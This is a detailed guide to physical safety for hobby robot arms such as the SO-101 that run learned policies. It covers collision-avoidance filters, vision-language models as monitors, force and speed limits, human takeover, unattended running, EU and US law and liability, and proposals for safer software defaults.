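To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues added everyday objects to 16 simulated LIBERO tasks, either near the target or in the arm's path. The resulting benchmark, SafeLIBERO, has 1,600 episodes. The table compares π0.5 alone with π0.5 plus AEGIS when the policy controlled the gripper's position and rotation.

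| Task group | Episodes without a collision | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14% → 68% | 59% → 69% |
| Goal | 20% → 77% | 60% → 83% |
| Object | 18% → 71% | 58% → 73% |
| Long | 17% → 60% | 54% → 46% |
| Average | 17% → 69% | 58% → 68% |

The filter prevented most of the collisions, and success rates usually rose because the arm no longer knocked obstacles into its path. But collisions still occurred in nearly a third of episodes. Hu and colleagues mainly blame the vision system, which sometimes chose the wrong obstacle, misplaced it or underestimated its size. In long tasks, avoiding an obstacle can also move the arm into positions that were rare in the policy's training data, and the policy may not recover.

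They also tried AEGIS on a real Franka arm with stereo cameras, in two tasks with two levels of difficulty. They report that π0.5 hit the obstacles and AEGIS avoided them, but they show this only in a video, without success or collision rates. On an SO-101, the gripper's ellipsoid would also have to allow for several centimetres of position error. AEGIS looks useful for protecting stationary objects such as a vase, but there is no good evidence yet that it can protect a moving hand.

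The arms of a two-armed kit can also hit each other. In *CoFreeVLA*, Liu, Ou and Zhang (2026) trained a small model to predict when two arms will collide with each other or with an object they hold. When the predicted risk is too high, their software blocks the VLA's command and moves the arms apart. Across five tasks, the average collision rate fell from 54% to 23% and success rose from 45% to 61%. Because the method learns to estimate risk from data, it lacks even the conditional guarantee of a barrier function.

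### Vision-language models as safety monitors

An owner might also consider using a general vision-language model to watch the cameras and signal a stop. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tested this with TouchSafeBench, a set of short clips of a simulated mobile robot sharing rooms with a person. In one task the model had to classify the robot as safe, touching the scene or touching the person, and in the other it had to predict a collision.

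The main score is Macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for each class. F1 combines the share of the model's answers for a class that were right with the share of real cases it found. Among the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest at recognising the present state, with 56%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at early warning, with 51%. A human expert who saw all the camera views scored 74% and 75% respectively.

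False alarms were common too. With all the views, GPT-5.5 warned of a collision in 74% of near misses, compared with 22% for the expert. An operator who gets that many false alarms will soon ignore them or turn the monitor off. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google trained for robotics, raised fewer false alarms, but its Macro-F1 was no better.

OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, which may score higher. A tabletop arm under a fixed camera may also be easier to judge than the benchmark's mobile robot in furnished rooms. Speed is still a problem, because the clips of imminent human collisions ended 0.17 to 0.67 seconds before contact, and a correct answer that takes two seconds comes too late. For now, such a model is better suited to checking that the table is clear before a run.

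### Why force limits still depend on low-level control

These visual checks all predict where the arm will be, which doesn't determine how hard it will press. In their survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argue that position commands alone can't keep forces safe, because a goal slightly inside a stiff surface can produce a large force. Keeping a force within limits requires a way to measure or estimate it, a controller that regulates it, and a mechanism that enforces hard limits while the robot runs.

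The survey also explains that a barrier function may fail during contact because the equations of the arm's motion change abruptly when the arm touches something, sticks or slides, and a single smooth safety condition may not hold across those changes. Even when a learned policy outputs a force or a stiffness, a lower-level controller has to apply it.

If an SO-101 is badly calibrated, a position filter can approve a goal position that is actually inside the table. Only the servo's torque limit and overload protection then protect a finger under the gripper, so although a visual filter should reduce collisions, it doesn't justify raising those limits.

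### Human takeover and reaction time

LeRobot's takeover mode, called `dagger`, lets a person correct a policy while it runs. Hugging Face's *Human-In-the-Loop Data Collection* advises intervening when the arm hesitates, leaves its expected path or is about to make an irreversible mistake. With the default keys, the procedure is:

1. The operator presses the space bar. The policy pauses, and the leader arm moves under power to match the follower's pose.
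2. The operator presses Tab, which frees the leader, and uses it to guide the follower out of trouble and finish the step.
3. The operator presses Tab again to end the correction and returns control to the policy, which continues from the arm's current pose.

Matching the two arms prevents a sudden jump when the person takes over. But the leader moves by itself during the first step, so the operator should keep their fingers out of its joints until it has stopped.

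The corrections can also improve the policy. ROBOTIS's *Turning Failures into Training Data Expert Intervention for VLA Fine-tuning* reports that adding 100 takeover episodes to 150 ordinary ones raised the success rate from 62% to 93%. Some of that gain may come from having more data, and the success rate does not measure whether contact was safe.

A person can only prevent accidents that develop slowly. While the operator notices a problem and reacts, the arm travels

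$$d = v\,(t_{\text{person}} + t_{\text{stop}}).$$

If someone watching closely with a hand on the switch needs a total of 0.5 seconds to stop the arm, the gripper moves 12 cm in that time at the starting configuration's 0.24 m/s. At 1.67 m/s it moves 84 cm, so the blow will usually land before the person reacts. Someone who first has to look up from a phone may need several seconds. Owners can measure their own delay by filming the arm and the switch together while a script makes an unexpected movement over an empty table.

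### When unattended running is defensible

According to Hugging Face's guide, LeRobot's default duration is 0, which means a policy runs indefinitely unless the owner sets a limit. Adding `--duration=30` is a simple precaution, but it takes effect only if the computer is working.

The `sentry` mode records continuously and uploads the episodes to the hub, every five episodes by default. Despite its name, it doesn't watch for danger. It also doesn't return the arm to its starting pose between episodes, and Telrandhe and Sharma's policy failed five times out of five under that condition. The owner can use the recordings to explain an accident afterwards, but they may show anyone who walks through the room, so the owner should check who can see the dataset. The `highlight` mode keeps the last 30 seconds in memory and saves them when someone presses a key, which is useful for recording near misses.

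Heavy arms, walking robots and mobile bases shouldn't run unattended, because a fall or a collision could seriously injure anyone who walks in. For an SO-101, running unattended is defensible if a barrier replaces the missing supervisor and all of these conditions hold:

- The arm is in a closed box or a locked room that children and pets can't enter. Opening the box cuts the motors' power.
- The arm handles only light, soft objects, and it can fall from any pose without breaking anything.
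- A plug-in timer cuts the power independently of the computer. A limit of 45 minutes is reasonable for continuous movement, since brnikita's servo reached 60 °C after 50.
- The room has a smoke alarm, and nothing flammable is near the motors or the power supply.
- The policy has already completed a long series of supervised runs with the same objects and limits.
- No language model or remote user can change the servo limits or restart the arm.

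In Bercik's overnight run, a language model had instructions not to ask whether the workspace was clear. That run would meet the last condition only if something outside the model's control protected the limits.

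## Finding out which safety standards and laws apply

A person's legal duties for an SO-101 arm depend mainly on what they do with it. A shop that sells the kit has to make sure it is safe, and a school has to protect its staff and pupils. Someone who uploads a free policy usually has few duties. These duties also depend on the country, the date the arm went on sale and the age of its intended users.

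### What the robot standards cover

A standard is voluntary unless a law, a contract or an insurer requires it. Meeting one can still help a manufacturer in the EU. Once the European Commission lists a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a machine built to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission, show that in April the Commission had not yet published its first list of standards under the new machinery rules.

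| Standard | Intended for | Fit with an SO-101 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218-1 and 10218-2:2025 | robots and robot cells in industry | poor, because the scope leaves out consumer products |
| ISO/TS 15066:2016 | industrial robots that share a workspace with people | its contact limits are a useful reference |
| ISO 13482:2014 | personal care robots, such as mobile household helpers | closer to an arm on wheels than to a desktop arm |
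| UL 3300 | service, education and entertainment robots, including consumer models | the closest, but written for finished products |

ISO has been revising ISO 13482 to cover service robots more widely, so anyone who cites it should check ISO's catalogue for the current edition.

These standards and laws all fit poorly with a kit that runs downloaded policies, because an assessor examines a finished robot with a known control system and use. The buyer of a kit assembles the arm, chooses the power supply and may load a different policy every day, so a certificate for one combination would be little evidence that another is safe.

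A seller could limit the robot's speed and force in hardware, so that no command can make it exceed safe levels. The assessor then wouldn't need to know which policy will run. The stock 12-volt SO-101 lacks this protection, because software can rewrite its servo limits.

### EU law in December 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for the design of machines. The General Product Safety Regulation covers consumer goods where more specific laws don't, and the Product Liability Directive determines who pays when a defective product injures someone. The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of products that contain software, and the AI Act covers AI systems in general.

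| Law | Position on 5 December 2026 | Still to come | Free and open-source software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 | the older Machinery Directive still applies | applies from 20 January 2027 | no exemption, but sharing it outside a business isn't supply to the market |
| General Product Safety Regulation 2023/988 | has applied since 13 December 2024 | – | the same |
| Product Liability Directive 2024/2853 | the 1985 directive still applies | covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 | exempt outside commercial activity |
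| Cyber Resilience Act 2024/2847 | manufacturers have had to report exploited flaws since 11 September 2026 | other main duties start on 11 December 2027 | exempt outside commercial activity, with lighter duties for organisations that maintain it |
| AI Act 2024/1689 | partly applies | high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | exempt unless high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency duties |

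The Product Liability Directive works through national laws, so the details vary between countries. The AI Act will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved most of the AI Act's requirements for AI in machinery into machinery law. The Commission must now add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the practical effect will depend on how the Commission writes them. The EU's consolidated text of the Machinery Regulation from 29 May 2026 predates the change, so readers need to consult Regulation 2026/1744 as well. A proposal, the European Parliament's *Amending certain Regulations as regards digitalisation and common specifications (Omnibus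 IV)*, would also amend the Machinery Regulation.

A policy that only moves the arm is probably not a high-risk system under the EU's AI Act. For AI in products, that classification depends on whether product law requires assessment by an outside body. The Machinery Regulation requires this assessment for machine-learning systems that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". SmolVLA does not ensure a safety function when it puts a cube in a box, unlike a learned collision detector that a company sells as protection for people.

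It is less clear whether a detector is "self-evolving" if its weights stay fixed after training. The Commission's guide to the Regulation should eventually help, although it won't be legally binding. Its drafting group hasn't fully agreed the text on AI-supported safety functions, according to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. If a detector built into a robot does need assessment by an outside organisation, known as a notified body, the assessment covers only that embedded system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026).

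### Someone who builds an arm for personal use

Under the Machinery Regulation, "manufacturer" includes anyone who makes a machine and puts it into service for their own use. Read literally, that covers a hobbyist who builds and uses an SO-101. Before first using it, the hobbyist would have to assess its risks, write technical documentation, sign a declaration of conformity and attach a CE mark, the manufacturer's sign that a product meets EU requirements.

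The Regulation exempts non-professionals from a manufacturer's duties when they substantially modify their own machine for their own use. Oddly, a hobbyist who buys a finished arm and fits stronger motors has none of these duties, while one who prints the same arm from scratch seems to have all of them. Authorities seem very unlikely to pursue someone over a desktop arm at home, and there seems to be no case of it.

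The exclusion for laboratory research probably doesn't cover an SO-101, even if its owner uses it for research. The exclusion applies to machines "specially designed and constructed for research purposes for temporary use in laboratories", whereas anyone can buy or print an SO-101. A one-off arm built for a university experiment could qualify.

The EU AI Act's duties for people who use AI systems don't cover purely personal use. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Act covers products made or distributed for consumers, so it largely doesn't apply to a robot arm that never leaves its builder's home.

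For this person, the force limits, trials and stops described earlier are voluntary in practice. They could still matter if the arm injures a visitor, who can usually sue for negligence. A court may then ask whether a careful owner would have fitted a power switch or kept people a metre away. Home insurance may not cover the claim, so it's worth asking the insurer before children visit.

### The seller of a kit or an assembled arm

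A seller in the EU first has to classify the product. An assembled SO-101 is almost certainly machinery, because it has linked, powered parts and a gripper for handling objects. The Machinery Regulation also counts an assembly as machinery when it lacks only the software for the manufacturer's intended application, so leaving the buyer to add a policy would not make the arm unfinished.

"Partly completed machinery" covers only equipment that can't perform a specific application by itself and is intended solely to become part of another machine. A bare arm made for mounting on someone else's mobile base might qualify. Its seller then provides assembly instructions and a declaration of incorporation, and the person who completes the machine has to make the whole machine comply.

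A box of loose parts is harder to classify because the definition of machinery refers to an assembly. A shop that sells a kit with instructions and everything needed for one working arm would be wise to treat the kit as a machine. If a court ruled that it wasn't one, the General Product Safety Regulation would still require the parts to be safe for consumers.

The SO-101 isn't on the Regulation's list of machines that need special assessment procedures, so its manufacturer can assess it without an outside body:

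1. Assess the risks, including those from foreseeable misuse.
2. Remove the hazards or reduce them by design, then add protective measures, and only then rely on warnings.
3. Write the technical documentation and keep it for at least ten years.
4. Sign the declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark.
5. Provide instructions, with essential safety information on paper if non-professionals might use the arm.
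6. Correct, withdraw or recall the arm if it turns out not to comply, and inform the authorities if it presents a risk.

The second step is the hardest for a kit like this. The table compares some of the Regulation's requirements with a stock arm running LeRobot.

| Requirement | Stock SO-101 |
|---|---|
| An emergency stop, unless it wouldn't reduce the risk | the owner has to arrange a power switch |
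| No moving part or held object falls when the power fails | a raised arm can fall and drop what it holds |
| Settings don't change in an uncontrolled way that creates a hazard | a power cut clears the speed limit, and LeRobot rewrites some gripper settings |
| The control system withstands foreseeable attacks | the policy server was open to takeover in versions up to 0.5.1 |
| The machine is stable or has suitable anchorage | the outstretched arm can topple without table clamps |

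These requirements apply only where the hazard exists, and a manufacturer who can't fully meet one with current technology must come as close as possible. The seller of a slow 7.4-volt arm could reasonably argue that a falling gripper presents little hazard, but that argument would be much weaker for OpenArm. The Regulation also forbids machines with self-evolving behaviour from moving outside their defined task and space. If that category includes robots driven by learned policies, a seller would need a workspace limit that the policy can't override.

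A shop that buys kits from outside the EU and sells them inside it is an importer. It must check that the manufacturer did the assessment, and add its own name and address. If it sells the kit under its own brand, it takes on all the manufacturer's duties. A shop that resells another company's kit has to check the CE mark, the declaration and the instructions. A CE mark on the power adapter isn't enough, because it covers only the adapter.

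The General Product Safety Regulation also requires manufacturers to report serious accidents to the authorities. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will forbid manufacturers to ship kits with known exploitable flaws and require them to provide security updates. A shop that preinstalled LeRobot with the server flaw described earlier (CVE-2026-25874) would then have to fix the flaw before selling the kit, even though someone else wrote the code.

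**Children's kits.** The EU's toy rules apply to products for play by children under 14. The current Toy Safety Directive doesn't cover equipment for teaching in schools under an adult instructor, so a kit may be exempt if it is sold only to schools but covered if it is sold in a toy shop. Regulation (EU) 2025/2509 replaces the Directive from 1 August 2030. In the United States, a product intended primarily for children of 12 or younger needs a certificate and testing by an accepted laboratory, and toys must meet the standard ASTM F963. A "14+" label isn't decisive if the advertising shows eight-year-olds using the arm.

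In the United States, no federal safety standard seems to exist specifically for robot arm kits, and sellers don't need approval before putting one on the market. The Consumer Product Safety Act covers products for use in homes and schools. A manufacturer, importer, distributor or retailer who learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must generally report it to the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours. UL 3300 certification is voluntary, although a large retailer may require it.

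Great Britain still applies the Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008, which came from the EU's older machinery directive. A seller can't assume that the EU's new requirements apply there from the same date.

### The author of free software

The Machinery Regulation has no exemption for open-source software, but its duties for suppliers apply only to products supplied "in the course of a commercial activity". That excludes a volunteer who publishes a servo driver, but it may include a company that gives software away, because the definition covers free supply. If a company separately markets software intended to keep people safe, such as a program that stops the arm when a hand comes near, that software may be a safety component that needs a CE mark.

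The new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product but exempts free and open-source software that its author develops or supplies outside commercial activity. A shop that builds such software into its kit is liable for the software's defects instead of the author. The Cyber Resilience Act has a similar exemption and places lighter duties on organisations that maintain open-source software for commercial use without selling it.

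Whether LeRobot counts as commercial activity under the Cyber Resilience Act is unclear. Hugging Face doesn't charge for it, but the software connects to the company's hub and can rent a cloud machine for training. According to a recital in the Act, one sign of commercial activity is that the software helps its maker earn money from other services. Hugging Face could argue that anyone can run LeRobot without paying the company. No court appears to have decided the question.

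Authors often rely on their licences, which typically disclaim all warranties, as LeRobot's Apache 2.0 licence does. A disclaimer can help against a claim by a user who accepted the licence, but an injured bystander never accepted it. EU product liability law also doesn't let a manufacturer exclude its liability by contract.

In the United States, state law governs most product liability claims, and courts haven't settled when software counts as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed some product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed. That early ruling concerned a commercial app, so it is only weak evidence of how a court would treat a free robot library. An author who hides a known dangerous fault is in a weaker legal position in any country.

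### The uploader of a policy

Someone who uploads a policy for free, and not as part of a business, has few binding duties in the EU. The AI Act doesn't apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to its transparency rules. The July changes did not alter this exemption. A checkpoint whose licence forbids commercial use may not count as open source, so the uploader should check the licence.

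A company that publishes a policy to sell more robot arms, or a person who charges for checkpoints, is probably acting commercially, so product liability law could apply to the policy. But the Directive covers software and not mere information, and lawyers could argue about which one a file of weights is. The stronger view is probably that weights are software, because they determine what the arm does.

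A university that tests a policy before release can usually rely on the AI Act's research exclusion. According to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the exclusion doesn't apply to testing in real-world conditions, so it probably covers a trial on a laboratory bench but may not cover one in somebody's kitchen. Consumer and product safety law applies alongside the AI Act, so an exemption from the Act doesn't allow a seller to supply an unsafe robot arm.

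None of these exemptions protects someone who deliberately uploads a backdoored policy, because ordinary criminal law and claims for intentional harm would apply. The law is much less clear for cases that fall between deliberate sabotage and carelessly forgetting to mention the 12-volt motors. Describing the arm, its limits and the test conditions is therefore voluntary for most uploaders.

The Cyber Resilience Act's recitals say that merely hosting software on an open repository isn't supplying it to the market. That helps a model hub, but not one that promotes a particular policy as its own.

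### The school or employer

EU employers must assess the risks to their workers, provide suitable equipment and train people to use it. These duties come from Framework Directive 89/391 and Work Equipment Directive 2009/104, which each country has written into national law. Apprentices and trainees count as workers, but ordinary pupils generally don't. National rules on schools and negligence protect them instead.

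Like a hobbyist, a school that builds an arm from separately bought parts can become its legal manufacturer. The paperwork is harder for a school to ignore, because inspectors visit and staff use the arm at work. A school can avoid most of this paperwork by buying a kit whose seller has already done the assessment.

Loading a new policy probably doesn't make the school a manufacturer. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change to a machine is a "substantial modification" only if three things are true:

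- The manufacturer didn't foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- The new risk calls for guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or for extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong.

Mounting the arm on a narrow cart is a better example of a substantial modification than loading a learned policy. The cart may need ballast to stop it tipping over, whereas the seller of a kit for learned policies foresees that buyers will load them. The exemption for non-professional users wouldn't cover a teacher who mounts the arm on a cart for a lesson.

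The AI Act also requires a school or employer that uses AI to support its staff's AI literacy, though since July it has expressly not required any particular level of literacy. For an SO-101, a sensible way to comply is to teach staff how the robot's policy fails and where the power switch is.

In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards. OSHA, the agency that enforces the Act, has no standard specifically for robots, but its general rules on machine guarding can apply. Federal OSHA doesn't cover employees of state and local governments, so a teacher at a public school has this protection only in a state with its own OSHA-approved plan. Pupils aren't employees, so they have to rely on other laws. Great Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 also requires employers to protect people who aren't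 their staff, including pupils.

### A pupil hurt in class

Suppose that in March 2027 a shop imports an SO-101 kit and sells it under its own brand. A teacher assembles it correctly and downloads a free policy that a stranger uploaded to a hub. During a lesson the arm swings at full speed, and the corner of the gripper injures a pupil's eye.

Under EU law, the shop is the easiest to hold liable. It counts as the manufacturer because the kit carries its brand. The pupil has to prove that the kit was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that the shop was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable uses and users.

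The shop would argue that the policy, not the kit, moved the arm. The shop isn't automatically liable for a stranger's policy because its arm can run one. The pupil's lawyer would answer that a kit for running downloaded policies should limit the arm's speed by default, since a bad policy is foreseeable and a limit costs nothing to add. The lawyer's argument seems stronger, particularly if the shop sold the kit to schools.

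Missing paperwork could also count against the shop in court. A court can presume that the product was defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of injury the pupil suffered, or if the shop fails to disclose evidence the court has ordered it to produce. The teacher's mistakes wouldn't normally reduce what the shop owes the pupil, though the shop might recover part of the money from the school.

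If that individual kit had first gone on the EU market in November 2026, the 1985 directive would apply even if the accident happened in 2027. The pupil would then have less help with evidence, and it would be less clear whether software counted as a product.

In the EU, national law decides whether the school or the teacher was negligent. Letting a pupil lean over a robot running an untested policy at full speed would be hard to defend. In Germany, statutory accident insurance covers pupils without proof of fault. In return, pupils can usually sue the school or teacher only for intentional harm. The insurer can still try to recover its costs from the shop.

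**United States.** State law governs the claim. The pupil could argue that the shop sold a badly designed kit or gave inadequate warnings. In many states, the design claim requires the pupil to show that a safer alternative design was possible. A default value for LeRobot's relative target limit is an obvious candidate, as is a speed limit in the servos. Some states protect retailers that only pass on a manufacturer's product, but this defence would be weaker if the shop sold the kit under its own brand. A claim against a public school may face government immunity and short deadlines.

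| Who | EU | United States | Apparently undecided by any court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | liable without fault if the kit was defective | product liability or negligence | whether an arm without default limits is defective |
| Teacher and school | depends on national law | negligence, with possible immunity | what care a teacher owes when running a stranger's policy |
| Uploader | probably exempt from product liability, but not from claims for negligence | possibly negligence | whether policy weights are a product |
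| LeRobot's developers | depends on whether they act commercially | possibly negligence or product liability | whether free robot software is commercial |
| Model hub | unlikely unless it presents the policy as its own | may claim immunity as a host of other people's content | whether that immunity covers a policy that moves a machine |

The uploader may also be impossible to find, or have no money. The pupil's family would probably seek compensation from the shop and the school, which are easier to identify and more likely to have insurance.

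All of these claims would depend on evidence that is easy to lose. Cutting the power is the right response when someone is hurt, but it erases some of the servo settings. A school can save all the servo settings at the start of each lesson, along with the exact checkpoint revision, the command that started it and the calibration file. After an accident, it should leave the arm unpowered and copy the logs before anyone updates the software.

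## Choosing safe defaults and sharing norms

Most of the precautions described so far work only if the owner knows about them. Someone who doesn't know about a hazard won't look for the setting that reduces it, so much depends on the defaults set by robot software maintainers, kit sellers, the hubs that host policies, and anyone who publishes a policy or teaches with a robot arm.

### From a 5-degree cap to no cap

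Hugging Face's LeRobot once had a cautious default for the two-armed ALOHA robot. An early configuration file capped each commanded move at 5° from the joint's current position. A comment headed "FOR SAFETY, READ THIS" told users that they could raise or remove the cap as they grew more confident, and advised them to control only the grippers at first, then add the other motors a few at a time.

Every arm in Hugging Face's August 2026 driver reference has the cap unset. The reference doesn't list ALOHA, so it doesn't show whether that robot's default changed. The Koch arm never had a default cap, because the change that introduced the setting, preserved in D-Robotics' copy, left it empty for that arm. Newer drivers also leave it unset.

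Neither the original change nor the driver reference gives a reason for leaving the cap off by default. The most likely reason is convenience, because a cap makes movement less smooth, as Trossen Robotics acknowledges even while recommending one for a first run. The weakness of small arms could explain the choice for the Koch and SO-101, but not for OpenArm or the reBot B601. LeRobot's maintainers do accept some default limits. The reBot driver, for example, sets joint limits and a gripper torque ratio of 0.07, presumably 7% of the motor's maximum.

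A comment describing a default can also go out of date. Trossen Robotics' copy of the ALOHA file still has the comment that motor rotations are "capped at 5 degrees by default", but the value below it is `null`, which means no cap. Anyone who trusts the comment will run a strong arm without the limit they think it has. If the program printed its active limits at every connection, users wouldn't have to rely on the comment.

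### What happened with 3D printers

The open-source 3D printing community has already had this argument over a more serious hazard. A printer's firmware, the program on its control board, heats the nozzle to about 200 °C and uses a temperature sensor to determine when to stop. If the sensor falls out of the heater, it measures the cooler air and the firmware keeps heating, possibly until something catches fire. Printer owners call this thermal runaway.

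After the temperature sensor on a friend's 3D printer came loose, alexborro wrote a safeguard for Marlin, a widely used printer firmware (*Add "Thermal Runaway Protection" feature*, 2014). Once the nozzle had reached its target temperature, the code turned off the heaters and motors if the reading stayed more than 4 °C below the target for over 40 seconds. The safeguard was off by default, and users had to edit a file to enable it.

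The Marlin firmware turned on thermal runaway protection by default on 10 May 2015, according to its change log. In *Combine thermal runaway and watch-period*, the developer Lahteine replaced the old settings with two switches, both on in the standard configuration and in the examples for particular printers. The firmware also would not build with some outdated settings and showed the user which switch to set.

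Many printers went without the safeguard for years because their sellers shipped older or altered firmware. On the forum of OctoPrint, a program for controlling printers, one user traced the firmware of a Wanhao printer to February 2014, before the safeguard existed. The most notorious machine was the Anet A8, which originally lacked it. In Fabbaloo's *Understanding Thermal Runaway* (2025), Kerry Stevenson describes from memory a fire in which one of these printers ignited hairspray and magician's flash paper, and someone died. An official record, *Andrews Farm house fire update* (Freeman, 2018), attributes a house fire in South Australia that caused $200,000 of damage to a faulty 3D printer, but doesn't mention the firmware.

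OctoPrint's developer responded by warning users whose printers had firmware known to be unsafe. In April 2018, *Add new capability to report if Thermal Protection is enabled* (andrivet, 2018) made Marlin report whether the safeguard was on, so that OctoPrint could check. In the discussion of that change, OctoPrint's developer expected some sellers to disable the safeguard anyway, to hide the effects of poor sensors. According to Fabbaloo, all desktop printers of this type now have the safeguard, while All3DP's *Thermal Runaway (3D Printer)* reports that most have it activated by default.

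Nobody seems to have measured how many fires the new default prevented. But the history shows that volunteers can change a default within a year, and that the change may take much longer to reach buyers. The same delay is likely with robot arms. Seeed Studio tells its customers to install LeRobot from Seeed's own copy, so they would get a safer default only after Seeed updated that copy.

The comparison is imperfect because thermal protection normally acts only when something is wrong, while a cap on movement also limits a healthy arm. Printer firmware does have a milder version of this trade-off. Duet3D's *Fire safety* warns that strict settings can stop a print midway and lax ones can leave a fire hazard.

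### When common sense is enough

One could reasonably argue that a small arm needs only common sense. An SO-101 pushes sideways with about 8 N at full reach, and there is no public record of a serious injury. Parents let children use scissors and hot glue. Warnings about minor hazards can also teach people to ignore warnings, and every extra safety step may put off a beginner.

This is largely right for an attentive adult whose hands are the only thing within the arm's reach. It works less well when the danger is hard to see. An arm that looks idle may be waiting for its next commands, and nobody can tell by looking at the arm that its policy uses the wrong zero positions.

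A sensible limit for pressing force is 50 N, the maximum for Class I industrial robots. Ferraro and colleagues explain that 50 N is below the onset of pain for every body area in the Mainz study. Even on a contact area of 0.5 cm², it produces 100 N/cm², which is also below the pain limits. The limit is borrowed from industrial robotics because the standard excludes consumer products (ISO, *Robotics*, 2025).

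For blows, the line depends on mass and speed. With the earlier spring formula and the Class I speed of 0.25 m/s, a rigid arm reaches the 65 N limit for the face at a moving mass of

$$m = \frac{F^2}{k v^2} = \frac{65^2}{75{,}000 \times 0.25^2} \approx 0.9\ \text{kg}.$$

Class I allows 10 kg, which by the same formula could hit a face with more than 200 N. The stricter figure suits a home better because people lean over tables. The comparison table shows three arms alongside these limits and gives force as the push 3 cm from the elbow's axis. An arm that straightens against an obstacle can push harder.

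| Arm | Push | Moving mass | Top speed, one joint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested limit | 50 N | 0.9 kg | 0.25 m/s |
| SO-101, 7.4-volt servos on 5 V | about 46 N | 0.49 kg | about 1.2 m/s |
| SO-101, 12 V | 98 N | 0.49 kg | 1.67 m/s |
| OpenArm | about 590 N | 5.5 kg | not measured |

At its top speed, the 5-volt SO-101 could hit a hand with up to about 240 N, which is within the 280 N limit for an impact. The same blow to a face would be nearly four times the limit for a face. Common sense is enough for this arm if faces stay out of reach and the gripper holds nothing sharp or hot. It isn't enough for OpenArm at any useful speed, because that arm is too strong and heavy.

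### The proposals and their costs

| Proposal | Who would act | Harm it would reduce | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on until switched off | maintainers | fast blows and hard pushes | slower arms, some failed policies |
| Low-force first run | maintainers | wild movements from a mismatched policy | a few minutes per checkpoint |
| Stop switch in every kit | sellers | a trapped hand when the computer freezes | a switch and its wiring |
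| Signed checkpoints without code | hubs | hijacked computers and altered files | converting old files, managing keys |
| Full policy page | publishers | running a policy on the wrong arm or at the wrong force | perhaps half an hour |
| Shared incident reports | maintainers and hubs | repeats of a known fault | someone's time to check reports |
| Age guidance | sellers and teachers | injuries to children's faces and eyes | supervision, some lost sales |

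### Software maintainers

For the SO-101, the most useful default would be a speed limit of about 40° per second that stays on until the user switches it off. When one joint moves, this would cut the upper estimate for a blow to the face from 320 N to about 46 N. LeRobot's maintainers would have to add a setting for the limit and have the software write the value at every connection, because the servo loses it when the power goes off. A 5° cap is a good second default, mainly because it limits pushing.

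The best objection to new default limits is that they could stop working arms from doing their tasks. A policy trained on fast demonstrations may fail at the lower speed, and the arm's owner may get annoyed and turn off every limit for good. Maintainers can avoid most of this by applying the limits only to newly configured arms. For existing arms, the software could refuse to start until the owner enters a numerical limit or "none", much as Marlin's build check did. This would take each owner a minute, and those who chose "none" would know that the arm had no limit.

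The limit should be set in the arm's configuration rather than in the checkpoint. Otherwise, a stranger who uploads a policy could also choose how fast the arm moves. UniLabSim similarly leaves the threshold for each step to the robot's controller. Some products already have limits on by default. FastCrest's *guard* describes a policy server that starts clamping commands to the arm's permitted ranges as soon as the user names the type of arm. The server also reports in each reply whether it clamped anything. Seeed treats "unlimited speed" on its B601 RS arm as a special option, and tells users to match the poses of the two arms before choosing it.

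LeRobot could detect when an arm is running a checkpoint for the first time and limit it to half torque and low speed. After, say, three runs, it would prompt the owner to choose whether to restore the normal limits. This would reveal swapped cameras and wrong joint units while the arm is less able to do damage.

A slow run is meant to find wild movements, which usually appear within seconds. It is a poor test of whether the policy can do its task, so some owners will see it as wasted time. The software shouldn't reduce the torque too far, because the shoulder needs about 30% to hold the arm up. ALOHA's advice to start with the grippers is still good for a person with a leader arm, but it doesn't suit a policy designed to run with all the joints moving.

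### Kit sellers

Kit sellers should include a stop switch in the follower arm's power lead, because it would work even if the computer froze. Owners can already cut the power by pulling out the plug, but the plug is often behind the table. Using the switch makes a raised arm fall, though a falling SO-101 releases less than 1 J. Sellers of heavier arms should also supply a support. Designers should add the switch to the published parts list for people who print their own arms instead of buying a kit.

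According to IBF Solutions, ISO 10218-2:2025 requires industrial robot applications to have an emergency stop, which by default must meet a specified level of reliability. A hobby kit can't match that cheaply. A commenter on Hackaday's *3D Printer Halts And Catches Fire* (2018) argues that people grossly underestimate the cost of regulatory testing for a printer. A seller can avoid much of this cost by using an ordinary switch and not advertising it as a certified emergency stop.

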